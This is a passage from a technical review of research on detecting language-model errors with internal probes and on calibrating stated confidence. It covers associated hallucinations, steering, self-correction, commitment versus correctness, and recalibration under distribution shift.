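Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked whether some wrong answers come about in the same way. The correct completion of "Barack Obama was born in the city of" is "Honolulu", but a model may write "Chicago" because its training text so often mentions Obama and Chicago together. This is an associated hallucination, a wrong answer produced by a strong learned link with the subject. If a model has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston and writes that she was born in Portland, the error is an unassociated hallucination. (The paper also gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago"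 as a correct use of the same link. In fact Obama taught there and studied elsewhere, so this looks like an associated error too.)

The researchers turned 12,293 facts from the database Wikidata into prompts and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete them with greedy decoding. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from later tokens to the subject and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. If $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ the one after blocking, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

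$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence is 0 when blocking changes nothing and $\log 2$ when the two distributions have no tokens in common. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and otherwise as unassociated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16 per cent of its errors were associated, compared with 14 per cent of Mistral's.

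Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5 per cent of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1 per cent were associated errors and 94 per cent were unassociated errors. For those with the most views, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 per cent, so about three in ten errors were associated. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors will make up more of the errors they see than the overall 16 per cent.

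The researchers trained a separate probe to detect each of the two kinds of error. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested it on 200 of each. They also scored answers by their token probability and by the subject's page views. The table gives mean AUROCs over five random splits.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
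|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention from last token to subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For LLaMA, the probes detected unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 but associated ones with only 0.58 to 0.69. Answer probability dropped from 0.86 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

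An evaluation that pools all errors can hide this failure. For a fixed score, the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. For answer probability in LLaMA, that gives

$$0.16 \times 0.49 + 0.84 \times 0.86 \approx 0.80$$

This looks respectable, although the score is useless for about one error in six. These errors may overlap with the consistent errors that Orgad and colleagues' probes identified poorly.

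Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse one kind of error while keeping its correct answers. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, it refused 82 per cent of new unassociated errors. It refused 28 per cent of associated errors, about the same rate as for correct answers (29.5 per cent). After training on 1,000 associated errors, it refused only 33 per cent of new associated errors and 23.5 per cent of unassociated ones.

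Missing knowledge doesn't explain all errors in larger commercial models either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates, then tested them on each of the two relevant facts separately. One Claude configuration got both facts right in isolation for 61 per cent of the questions where it had chosen wrongly. A signal that only measures whether the model has the relevant knowledge would probably miss many of these errors.

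### What the labels build in

Cheang and colleagues also found that attention flows strongly from the subject to the last token in both associated errors and correct answers, and more weakly in unassociated errors. This finding is circular because they had labelled the errors by blocking that attention, so the associated ones had to depend on it.

They acknowledge this and offer two further interventions as independent checks, though I think the checks are only partly independent. Corrupting the hidden states of either the subject or the last token also changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, but less for unassociated errors.

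The subject's hidden state reaches the last token through attention, so if blocking attention changes an answer, corrupting the subject's state should usually change it too.

The detection results are less circular, because Wikidata determined which answers were wrong, but the threshold still affects them. Every associated error lies above the average divergence for correct answers, while the correct answers lie on both sides of it. If half the correct answers fall below the threshold and the other half have the same distribution of divergences as the associated errors, divergence alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, with stronger dependence on the subject indicating an error. A probe could reach 0.69 by detecting part of this difference, without any information about truth. Comparing each associated error with a correct answer of equal divergence would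 remove the problem. The main finding still holds, because the flaw makes associated errors easier to detect.

A more serious limit is that the probes appear to have used hidden states from the prompt rather than from the finished answer. Probes at the exact answer token, which did best in Orgad and colleagues' tests, might detect more associated errors.

### Planting links in the training data

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, avoided the labelling problem by controlling what the model learned. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the researchers drew it at random. They trained small GPT-2-style models on this data and tested five detectors: perplexity, two entropy measures, an attention score and a linear probe.

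Some detectors worked well at $\rho = 0$, but their performance fell sharply as $\rho$ rose to 0.9. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B. After refusal training, stronger links also made models less likely to refuse questions about unknown people, and models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. The researchers varied the strength of the link and held the rest of the setup fixed, so this is good causal evidence that learned associations make errors harder to detect.

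For existing models, they estimated the strength of a link from Wikipedia by dividing the number of articles that mention the entities in both the question and the model's answer by the number that mention either. On the SimpleQA questions with the greatest overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. This result is only correlational, since questions with high overlap may differ in other ways, but it fits the controlled experiment.

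### Would associated errors look sharp?

These results suggest that in-context sharpness can miss some wrong answers. Because the hidden state at a subject can't depend on the words after it, "Chicago" should have a high activation score at "Obama" and a low contextual entropy, even when the question is about Obama's birthplace. Sharpness would then rank this wrong answer alongside correct ones, and Activation Decoding might make the model more likely to give it.

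This is an inference rather than an experimental result, because Chen and colleagues didn't separate associated from unassociated errors, and neither Cheang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested contextual entropy. It could be wrong because attention heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. Such a link could strongly affect the output without appearing in the vocabulary projection at the subject. Prompt positions after the relation might also activate "Honolulu" more than "Chicago".

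A simple, direct test would be to compute contextual entropy for LLaMA's 1,406 associated errors and its correct answers. An AUROC near 0.5 would confirm the inference.

### Steering along a correctness direction

Recall strength does not easily explain the results on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are often popular misconceptions that a model should have learned well. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes separated right from wrong answers on this benchmark with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models. For Qwen2-7B, the probe reached 0.94 and P(True) reached 0.64. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) did about as well as the hidden states.

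This is some of the best evidence for a signal that tracks truth. But the benchmark supplied the answers, so the probes may have detected differences in how people write true and false statements. The simplest versions of this explanation are unlikely, because length alone gave an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe reached 0.93 on unseen paraphrases.

The same work tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. During generation, the researchers added a multiple of it to the hidden state of every token at one layer:

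$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the steering. On 617 TruthfulQA questions, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had an error rate of 56 per cent without steering, 61 per cent at $\alpha = -5$ and 52 per cent at $\alpha = +5$. The difference between the two steered error rates was 9.1 points, compared with less than one point for random directions and for directions orthogonal to the probe's. Across six models, this difference ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

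The controls show that the effect depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the model, but they don't establish that the model uses this direction to represent truth. Steering along it might, for example, make answers more cautious, which can also reduce errors on TruthfulQA. The improvement over the unsteered model was only about four points. The results section describes the questions as held out, but according to the limitations section, the causal tests used each dataset's training partition.

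A second intervention, concept erasure, removed the correctness direction from the hidden states. Detection AUROC then fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models. The paper concludes that the direction is necessary for detection, but this applies only to the probe. Erasure is designed to remove any information about correctness that a linear classifier could use, so the result doesn't show whether the model itself needs the direction to answer correctly.

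### Error detection and self-correction

Asking models to check their own work gives better evidence that they use an internal assessment. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each question with its answer, asked whether the answer was correct (Y or N), and asked for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent.

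The model was a lenient judge. It accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. The researchers measured its ability to tell them apart as

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of correct answers accepted}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A value of 0 means no ability, and the model scored 1.67.

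The newline directly after the answer can attend to the question and the answer, but not to the request for a verdict, which comes later. A probe on this token at layer 30 predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. For wrong answers alone it reached 0.958, compared with 0.715 for token probability and stated confidence combined. A classifier using word features and text length reached 0.564 on all answers, and a probe on an early question token added nothing to the output signals. After the researchers controlled for P(IK), which they estimated from 20 sampled answers per question, the newline probe still improved predictions of whether the model would change its answer. So the model's assessment of its answer reflects more than question difficulty, and it exists before the model receives the request.

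These AUROCs are for predicting the model's verdict, not whether the answer is correct. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. The model accepted most of its wrong answers, so its internal assessment of them was usually mistaken.

The probe also weakly predicted which errors the model would correct. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer was right with an AUROC of 0.614. The combined output signals scored 0.475, which is below chance, so the gap of 0.139 overstates the probe's value. The text classifier reached 0.585 on second-answer correctness. If that figure covers the same 856 answers, the wording alone may account for much of the probe's success.

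To test what the model uses, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages from other questions. On a sample of 1,000 questions, this cut $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time.

| Token restored | Best layer | $d'$ after restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
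| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |
| One or nine tokens after the newline | none | about 0.09 |

Restoring the newline alone recovered 74 per cent of the lost ability. Probes could also predict the verdict from the tokens shortly after the newline, but restoring those tokens did nothing. Probes can therefore find a signal at a position where it has no effect on the model's behaviour.

Restoration doesn't show whether the newline holds an assessment of the answer or just a copy that later layers could assess. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, addressed this for stated confidence by swapping newline states between questions. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the model's stated confidence in a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised its stated confidence in a low-confidence one. Both effects were larger than the disruption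 from swapping states between answers of similar confidence. This is hard to explain if the newline holds only a copy of the answer.

The model doesn't depend on the newline, though. In the self-correction study, replacing the newline's state with an average changed $d'$ by at most 0.06. Replacing the last answer token's state at layer 22 instead reduced $d'$ to −0.21. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 with only the answer token's state replaced and 0.31 with the newline's state replaced as well. The newline therefore seems to hold a backup of information also available at the answer token. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

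### Correctness or commitment

A later experiment compared truth and commitment directly. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence, using a prompt that did not mention they could decline. In response to a separate prompt, each model then decided whether to give its answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

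In Gemma 4 31B, probes on the hidden state just after the answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. The decision probe beat stated confidence and token probability combined by about 0.12. The correctness probe did no better than that combination, so in this test the hidden states added no measurable information about whether the answer was right.

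Some gap between predicting the model's decision and predicting correctness is expected, because the model computes its decision from its own hidden states, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. A model that declined to answer whenever a noisy estimate of truth fell below a threshold would also show a gap. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing from stated confidence the part that calibrated token probability could predict. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with 0.49. If token probability captures most of the model's evidence about truth, stated confidence seems to contain a component related to commitment but not to truth.

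Steering can change commitment dramatically. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four answers and an option to abstain. For each question they computed the margin

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $C$ is the calibrated probability of an option. Their steering vector was the average hidden state for 25 questions with high margins minus the average for 25 with low margins. Going from the strongest push towards low confidence to the strongest push towards high confidence cut abstention from 66.5 to 7.0 per cent. Accuracy among the questions answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent.

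These figures imply that the share of all questions answered correctly rose from about 20 to 50 per cent. If the original answers stayed the same, roughly half of the additional answers were right, compared with 59 per cent of the original ones. Steering mostly changed how often the model answered, and the questions it had previously left unanswered were only slightly harder for it.

The effect on abstention is partly built into the vector, because the margin used to construct it includes the probability of abstaining. The same problem affects the paper's mediation analysis, which attributes 67 per cent of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the answers. The model abstains when abstaining has the highest probability, so this shift is nearly the same as the decision it is meant to explain.

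The steering test in Gemma 4 avoids much of this circularity. Kumaran built the vector from the confidence the model stated before any mention of abstaining, and removed the part it shared with a similar vector for token probability. Pushing towards low confidence still increased abstention. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The test covered only 200 questions and one model, but it is decent evidence that an internal state related to stated confidence influences whether the model answers or abstains. A correctness probe could pick up part of this state even if the state doesn't represent truth, because every model Kumaran tested abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

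## Measurements of calibration

Kumaran's experiments suggest that probes partly detect a model's commitment to an answer rather than whether the answer is true. The probes' scores could still be useful, because a user can act on a well-calibrated score without knowing what it represents inside the model.

### From a raw score to a probability

A logistic probe turns its raw score $z = w\cdot h + b$ into $p = \sigma(z)$, but only training makes that number an estimate of correctness. With $y$ as the outcome (1 or 0), training minimises the average of

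$$\ell(p,y) = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

If 70 per cent of a group of answers are right and the probe gives them all the same score, the average loss is lowest when that score is $p = 0.7$. However, a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training data, and its scores on new answers then tend to be too extreme.

Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too extreme. It replaces $\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(z/T)$ and chooses $T$ to minimise the loss on held-out labelled answers. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0.25, but 0.5 always stays at 0.5. The method therefore can't correct scores that are all too high. Platt scaling can, because it adds a constant to $z$ as well as rescaling it.

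Isotonic regression assumes no formula and finds the function that best fits the labelled answers in squared error without ever decreasing as the score rises. In the earlier five-answer example, the answers scored 0.2 and 0.7 were wrong, and those scored 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 were right. The answers at 0.4 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression averages their outcomes and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. It can merge misordered scores into a tie but can't reverse them. It also overfits badly when there are few labels, which is why it returns probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 here from only five answers.

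Contextual entropy needs a conversion of this kind before anyone can read it as a probability. The value of 2.246 for the almost perfectly sharp candidate in the earlier ten-token example, for instance, doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. To allow for prompt length as well, one could fit

$$p = \sigma\big(a + b\,(\log t - E)\big)$$

to labelled answers, where $t$ is the number of prompt tokens and $E$ the entropy. Chen and colleagues tested how well entropy ranks answers, which doesn't provide $a$ and $b$. Their top-50 test also suggests that one fit wouldn't suit all questions, since the share of activated answers that were right differed between their two datasets.

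### Forecasts of news events

Sarfati and colleagues report the clearest case of equal ranking and unequal calibration. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting, on questions from the OpenForesight dataset. One question asks which stadium will host the second leg of a 2025 football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. Most prompts include news articles. The model reasons in writing, then gives an answer and a probability. The prompt explains that a Brier rule determines the model's score.

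The model was overconfident. Its stated confidence averaged about 50 per cent, but it was right about 37 per cent of the time. Raising the sampling temperature made its answers to the same question much less consistent but hardly changed its average stated confidence.

The researchers trained probes to predict whether each forecast would prove correct. On 3,020 forecasts for 302 test questions, the chosen probe had an AUROC of 0.756 and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.758, so they ranked forecasts about equally well, although their calibration errors differed by a factor of two.

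| Questions | Probe ECE | Stated confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test set | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

Most of the error in stated confidence was at the top of the scale. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70 per cent of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44 per cent. Below 0.5, stated confidence was nearly calibrated. The probe's relative advantage was smaller on the Sky Sports and Al Jazeera questions, which differ from the training data in theme and format. Its ECE on Al Jazeera was higher than the ECE of stated confidence on the original test set.

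This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled forecasts, whereas the researchers used the stated confidence without adjustment. Since the two ranked answers equally well, applying Platt scaling or isotonic regression to the stated confidence, using the same labels, might have removed most of the difference in calibration. The result shows that a probe can produce calibrated numbers without a separate correction, but it does not show that the hidden states contained better information about correctness than the stated numbers did.

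Calibration also depended on how the probe combined the hidden states of different tokens. Attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, ranked answers well but gave overconfident scores. Covariance pooling ranked them about as well and was much better calibrated. It reduces each hidden state to two lists of 64 numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages these products over all tokens. This captures which features tend to occur together, unlike a plain average, which captures only their typical levels. The researchers seem to have chosen this design and its layer from 756 combinations of layer, pooling and position by comparing results on the test questions, so the ECE of 0.044 may be somewhat too low.

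Much of the signal was present before the model began to reason, since probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Results from a larger, 32-billion-parameter model in the same family were consistent with this. When the researchers made that model answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67 per cent of test questions, with almost the same stated confidence. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points.

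Sarfati and colleagues also removed single articles from the prompts. In 107 of the 460 cases where this moved the 8B model's stated probability by more than 0.05, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated samples. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5 per cent of those 107 cases. They call the probe a lie detector on this basis, which seems too strong because the probe's input includes the changed prompt, and because agreement between two confidence scores is not evidence that either is calibrated.

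### Two more models and competition mathematics

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the experiment with GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI, to check that the result didn't depend on forecasting training. They trained each probe on 11,835 answers to 3,945 questions and tested it on 2,960 answers.

| Model | Probe AUROC / ECE | Stated confidence AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
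| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 / 0.054 | 0.669 / 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 / 0.102 | 0.691 / 0.255 |

The probes also ranked answers better here, but some of the gain may come from the reasoning text, where the models sometimes drafted an answer or a probability before the final one. Excluding such responses reduced the AUROC gain for GLM-4.7-Flash to 0.055 (interval −0.006 to 0.111). For GLM-4.5-Air, the gain was 0.110 and clearly above zero. The best pooling method again varied. The reported probe for GLM-4.7-Flash used a plain average, although covariance pooling ranked answers better (AUROC 0.790). For GLM-4.5-Air, the attention probe had the best AUROC, but another probe had a slightly lower ECE (0.097).

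The same researchers made a fairer comparison in mathematics by recalibrating the rival signals. They used Qwen3-8B and a copy they had trained with DCPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards calibrated stated confidence separately from correct answers. They trained the probes on 3,999 problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on 580 answers to 145 problems from the AIME and AMC competitions.

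For the original model, the probe did better on both measures. Its AUROC was 0.894, against 0.752 for token probability, and its ECE was 0.083, against 0.270 for the best recalibrated alternative. For the DCPO model, the probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probability, but stated confidence had the lower ECE after isotonic regression, at 0.125 against 0.143 for the probe. The paper gives this difference in ECE as 0.040, which doesn't match the two figures, so its size is uncertain. After suitable training and recalibration, a model's stated confidence can therefore give better-calibrated probabilities than a probe, even when the probe is better at finding errors.

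### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Recalibration requires labelled questions, which may differ from the ones a user asks. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well corrections transfer to other question sets. They trained a logistic probe on Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the hidden state after the reasoning and just before the answer. They then tested the probe without changes on three other sets of factual questions, with 1,000 questions per set and ten sampled answers per question.

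| Test set | Share correct | Stated confidence ECE / AUROC | Probe ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 / 0.825 | 0.015 / 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 / 0.812 | 0.014 / 0.913 |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 0.436 / 0.705 | 0.078 / 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 / 0.627 | 0.075 / 0.704 |

The probe's ECE was between 5 and 38 times lower than that of stated confidence across these sets and a second model, Ministral-3-8B.

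Isotonic regression on the TriviaQA labels reduced the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence to 0.013 on new TriviaQA questions, as good as the probe. Recalibration therefore works when the labels come from the same kind of question, which supports the concern about the forecasting comparison. On the other three sets, however, the corrected confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.062 for the probe in the same round of tests. This is the best evidence for using hidden states to calibrate confidence, because correcting stated confidence would have been simpler.

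The SimpleQA result is weaker than its ECE of 0.075 suggests. One can split the Brier score into three parts, apart from a small error due to binning:

$$\text{Brier} \approx \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2 \;-\; \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}(\text{acc}_m - \text{acc})^2 \;+\; \text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$$

The first part is the penalty for miscalibration, the second is the credit for sorting answers into bins with different accuracy, and the third depends only on the overall accuracy. On SimpleQA, the probe's score was 0.019 − 0.004 + 0.061 = 0.076. Always predicting the overall accuracy of about 7 per cent would have given a better score, about 0.061, because the probe's penalty for miscalibration was larger than its credit for sorting. On EntityQuestions, the penalty rounded to zero and the credit was 0.098.

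The probe was well calibrated on factual questions mostly because its scores tracked which questions the model could answer. Among sampled answers to the same question, it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.650, about the same as ranking answers by how often they came up (0.637). A user can read the score as an estimate of the model's success rate on a question, but it is less reliable for choosing between two answers to that question.

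The probabilities were poorly calibrated outside factual questions. On the competition problems in MATH-500, the TriviaQA probe still ranked Qwen's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398.

### When the share of right answers changes

Accuracy differed greatly between these datasets, and a change in accuracy can ruin calibration by itself. Suppose a probe is calibrated on questions where 60 per cent of answers are right, and someone uses it where only 10 per cent are. Suppose also that right answers still receive the same spread of scores as before, and so do wrong answers, so that only the mix has changed. If $\pi$ is the old share of right answers and $\pi'$ the new one, a score of $p$ should become $p'$, where

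$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The share of right answers fell from 60% (odds of 1.5) to 10% (odds of 1/9), so the new odds are 4 × (1/9) / 1.5 ≈ 0.296, which gives $p' \approx 0.23$.

Counting answers gives the same result. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers at the old accuracy of 60 per cent, and 1,200 of the 6,000 right answers and 300 of the 4,000 wrong ones score 0.8. Then 80 per cent of the answers with that score are right. At the new accuracy of 10 per cent, the same rates give 200 of the 1,000 right answers and 675 of the 9,000 wrong ones a score of 0.8, so only 200 of the 875 answers with that score, or 23 per cent, are right.

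| Score fitted at 60% correct | Correct value at 10% correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.88 |

The AUROC doesn't change, because it compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. Someone monitoring only AUROC would therefore miss that most answers scored 0.8 were now wrong. Temperature scaling can't fix the error, because it would leave the 0.5 in the first row unchanged. The raw score has to be shifted instead, here by about −2.6.

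This formula works only when its assumption holds, though. Accuracy fell from 73 per cent on TriviaQA to 27 per cent on EntityQuestions, but Xi and colleagues still measured an ECE of 0.014. Applying the formula there would have turned a score of 0.8 into 0.35 and made a calibrated probe badly underconfident. Presumably the probe gave low scores to the extra questions the model couldn't answer, so its scores already reflected the lower accuracy.

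MATH-500 is an exception for a different reason: the probe's scores on mathematics must have been far too low. On TriviaQA, the probe gave right answers an estimated average score of about 0.89 and wrong ones about 0.30. With the same averages on MATH-500, where 94 per cent of the answers were right, the overall average score would have been about 0.86 and the ECE roughly 0.09. The measured ECE was 0.398.

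A user can't tell these situations apart from the scores alone. With 200 labelled answers from the new questions, the standard error on a 10 per cent success rate is about two percentage points, which is small enough to show that accuracy has changed. The user also needs to check how often answers are right at different scores before deciding whether to shift the scores.

### Teaching a model to state the probe's estimate

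Most users have no access to hidden states, so Xi and colleagues tried to train a model to state the probe's estimate in its responses. They sampled 20 responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions and replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's score. For example, they changed the confidence in the wrong answer "York" from 85 to 66. A second model discarded responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, the version without assistant training, on 10,000 of the remaining responses. In a variant, they used the probe's average score for the question instead of its score for each response.

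The table compares the results with two other training methods. One used the model's measured success rate on each question as the new confidence. The other, ConfTuner, is an earlier method that trains only the final confidence number, using a loss based on the Brier score.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA ECE / AUROC | Average of other three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 / 0.825 | 0.542 / 0.715 |
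| Trained on success rates | 0.093 / 0.878 | 0.227 / 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 / 0.913 | 0.125 / 0.815 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 / 0.928 | 0.113 / 0.783 |
| Trained on the probe's question averages | 0.012 / 0.930 | 0.099 / 0.785 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.014 / 0.948 | 0.062 / 0.795 |

Training on the probe's scores transferred most of the improvement to the model's stated confidence. Replacing the numbers was essential, since the same fine-tuning without that step left an average ECE of 0.522 on the three unfamiliar sets. The trained model didn't quite match the probe on those sets, and ConfTuner ranked answers better. But in 28 per cent of the ConfTuner responses that also mentioned a confidence while reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1 per cent after training on probe scores.

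Surprisingly, success rates made a worse target even though they were more accurate. With ten samples per question, their typical error was 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the probe's average. Xi and colleagues suspect that a model can learn the probe's estimates more easily because they come from information already in its hidden states, while it has to memorise the rest of the variation in success rates question by question. To test this, they combined the probe's ordering of the training responses with the success rates' values, which gave an ECE of 0.145 on unfamiliar sets. The opposite combination gave 0.233. This fits their explanation, though they ran the experiment only on Qwen.

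Another approach changes a model's stated confidence while it runs. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, first compared internal information about accuracy with stated confidence in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the base Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe on the prompt predicted the model's success rate over 50 attempts with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' weight vectors were almost orthogonal, with a cosine below 0.04.

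Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but fails to express it. Their probe supports the claim that the model has the information, at least for question-level success. The angle between the directions is weaker evidence, because the transfer experiments showed that very different directions can separate the same answers. When Miao and Ungar instead measured the directions as differences between averages, with a prompt that asked only for confidence, the cosine rose to 0.26.

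The cosine fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution. The paper attributes this to reasoning interfering with confidence. But the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and the prompt asked for the confidence first. The instruction to solve the problem must therefore have been enough to cause the drop.

They then used the probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, they converted the probe's output into a target probability with isotonic regression, looked up the hidden-state steering strength that produces that confidence on average, and had the model state its confidence 50 times. The table gives the ECE of the average stated confidence on the MATH dataset, as a decimal.

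| Model | Original stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These are large improvements, by factors of 3.4 to 10.6. But the steered number is a copy of the recalibrated probe's output and takes much more computation to produce. Anyone able to steer the model could report the probe's output directly, and the paper doesn't compare the two. The experiment is more useful as evidence that stated confidence can change without retraining than as a practical way to obtain a probability.

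### Estimating later confidence before the answer

Probes on finished answers tend to be better calibrated than probes on questions, but they require the model to answer first. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tried to get some of the benefit earlier. The method first trains a correctness probe on hidden states from after the answer. That probe gives each training example a score $t_i$ between 0 and 1. A second linear predictor $D$ then learns to reproduce the score from the hidden state before the answer, by minimising

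$$\sum_i \big(D(h_{\text{pre},i}) - t_i\big)^2$$

At the time of use, only $D$ is necessary. The likely benefit is that $t_i$ is less noisy than a right-or-wrong label.

Kale tested five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on factual, logical and mathematical questions. The table gives average ECEs from a comparison that used 600 training examples per domain.

| Domain | Ordinary probe before answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after answer |
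|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.104 |
| Logical | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| Mathematical | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.224 |

The distilled predictor closed about half to two-thirds of the gap and ranked answers better than the ordinary early probe in all three domains. Its calibration is still poor in absolute terms. Kale balanced the datasets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65 per cent, so a constant score of 0.5 would have an ECE of at most 0.15. Only the factual result has an ECE below that. Because of the balancing, the results also don't show how the method would perform at natural accuracies, where the base-rate problem arises.

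The paper reports that distillation works with as few as 25 examples, but this counts only the examples used to train the second predictor. Its targets came from the later probe, which was trained on the full training set of roughly a thousand labelled answers. With 500 examples, distillation reduced the average ECE on an unseen dataset in the same domain from 0.31 to 0.27. It brought no consistent improvement between domains, such as from factual to mathematical questions.

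Stronger models may need less help to state calibrated confidence on some questions. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of only 0.07 on factual questions when it stated its confidence before answering. On mathematics, answering first improved its ECE from 0.19 to 0.11 and its AUROC from 0.50 (chance level) to 0.79. Kale couldn't test whether a probe would do better, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights.

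### Practical limits

Access to weights is the most obvious obstacle, followed by the need for labelled answers. Checking calibration takes many labels because ECE is biased upwards in small samples, where chance differences between confidence and accuracy within a bin count as error in either direction. Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.015 for their probe on 10,000 TriviaQA answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on random subsets of 500. A user with 500 labelled answers could easily mistake a well-calibrated probe for a mediocre one.

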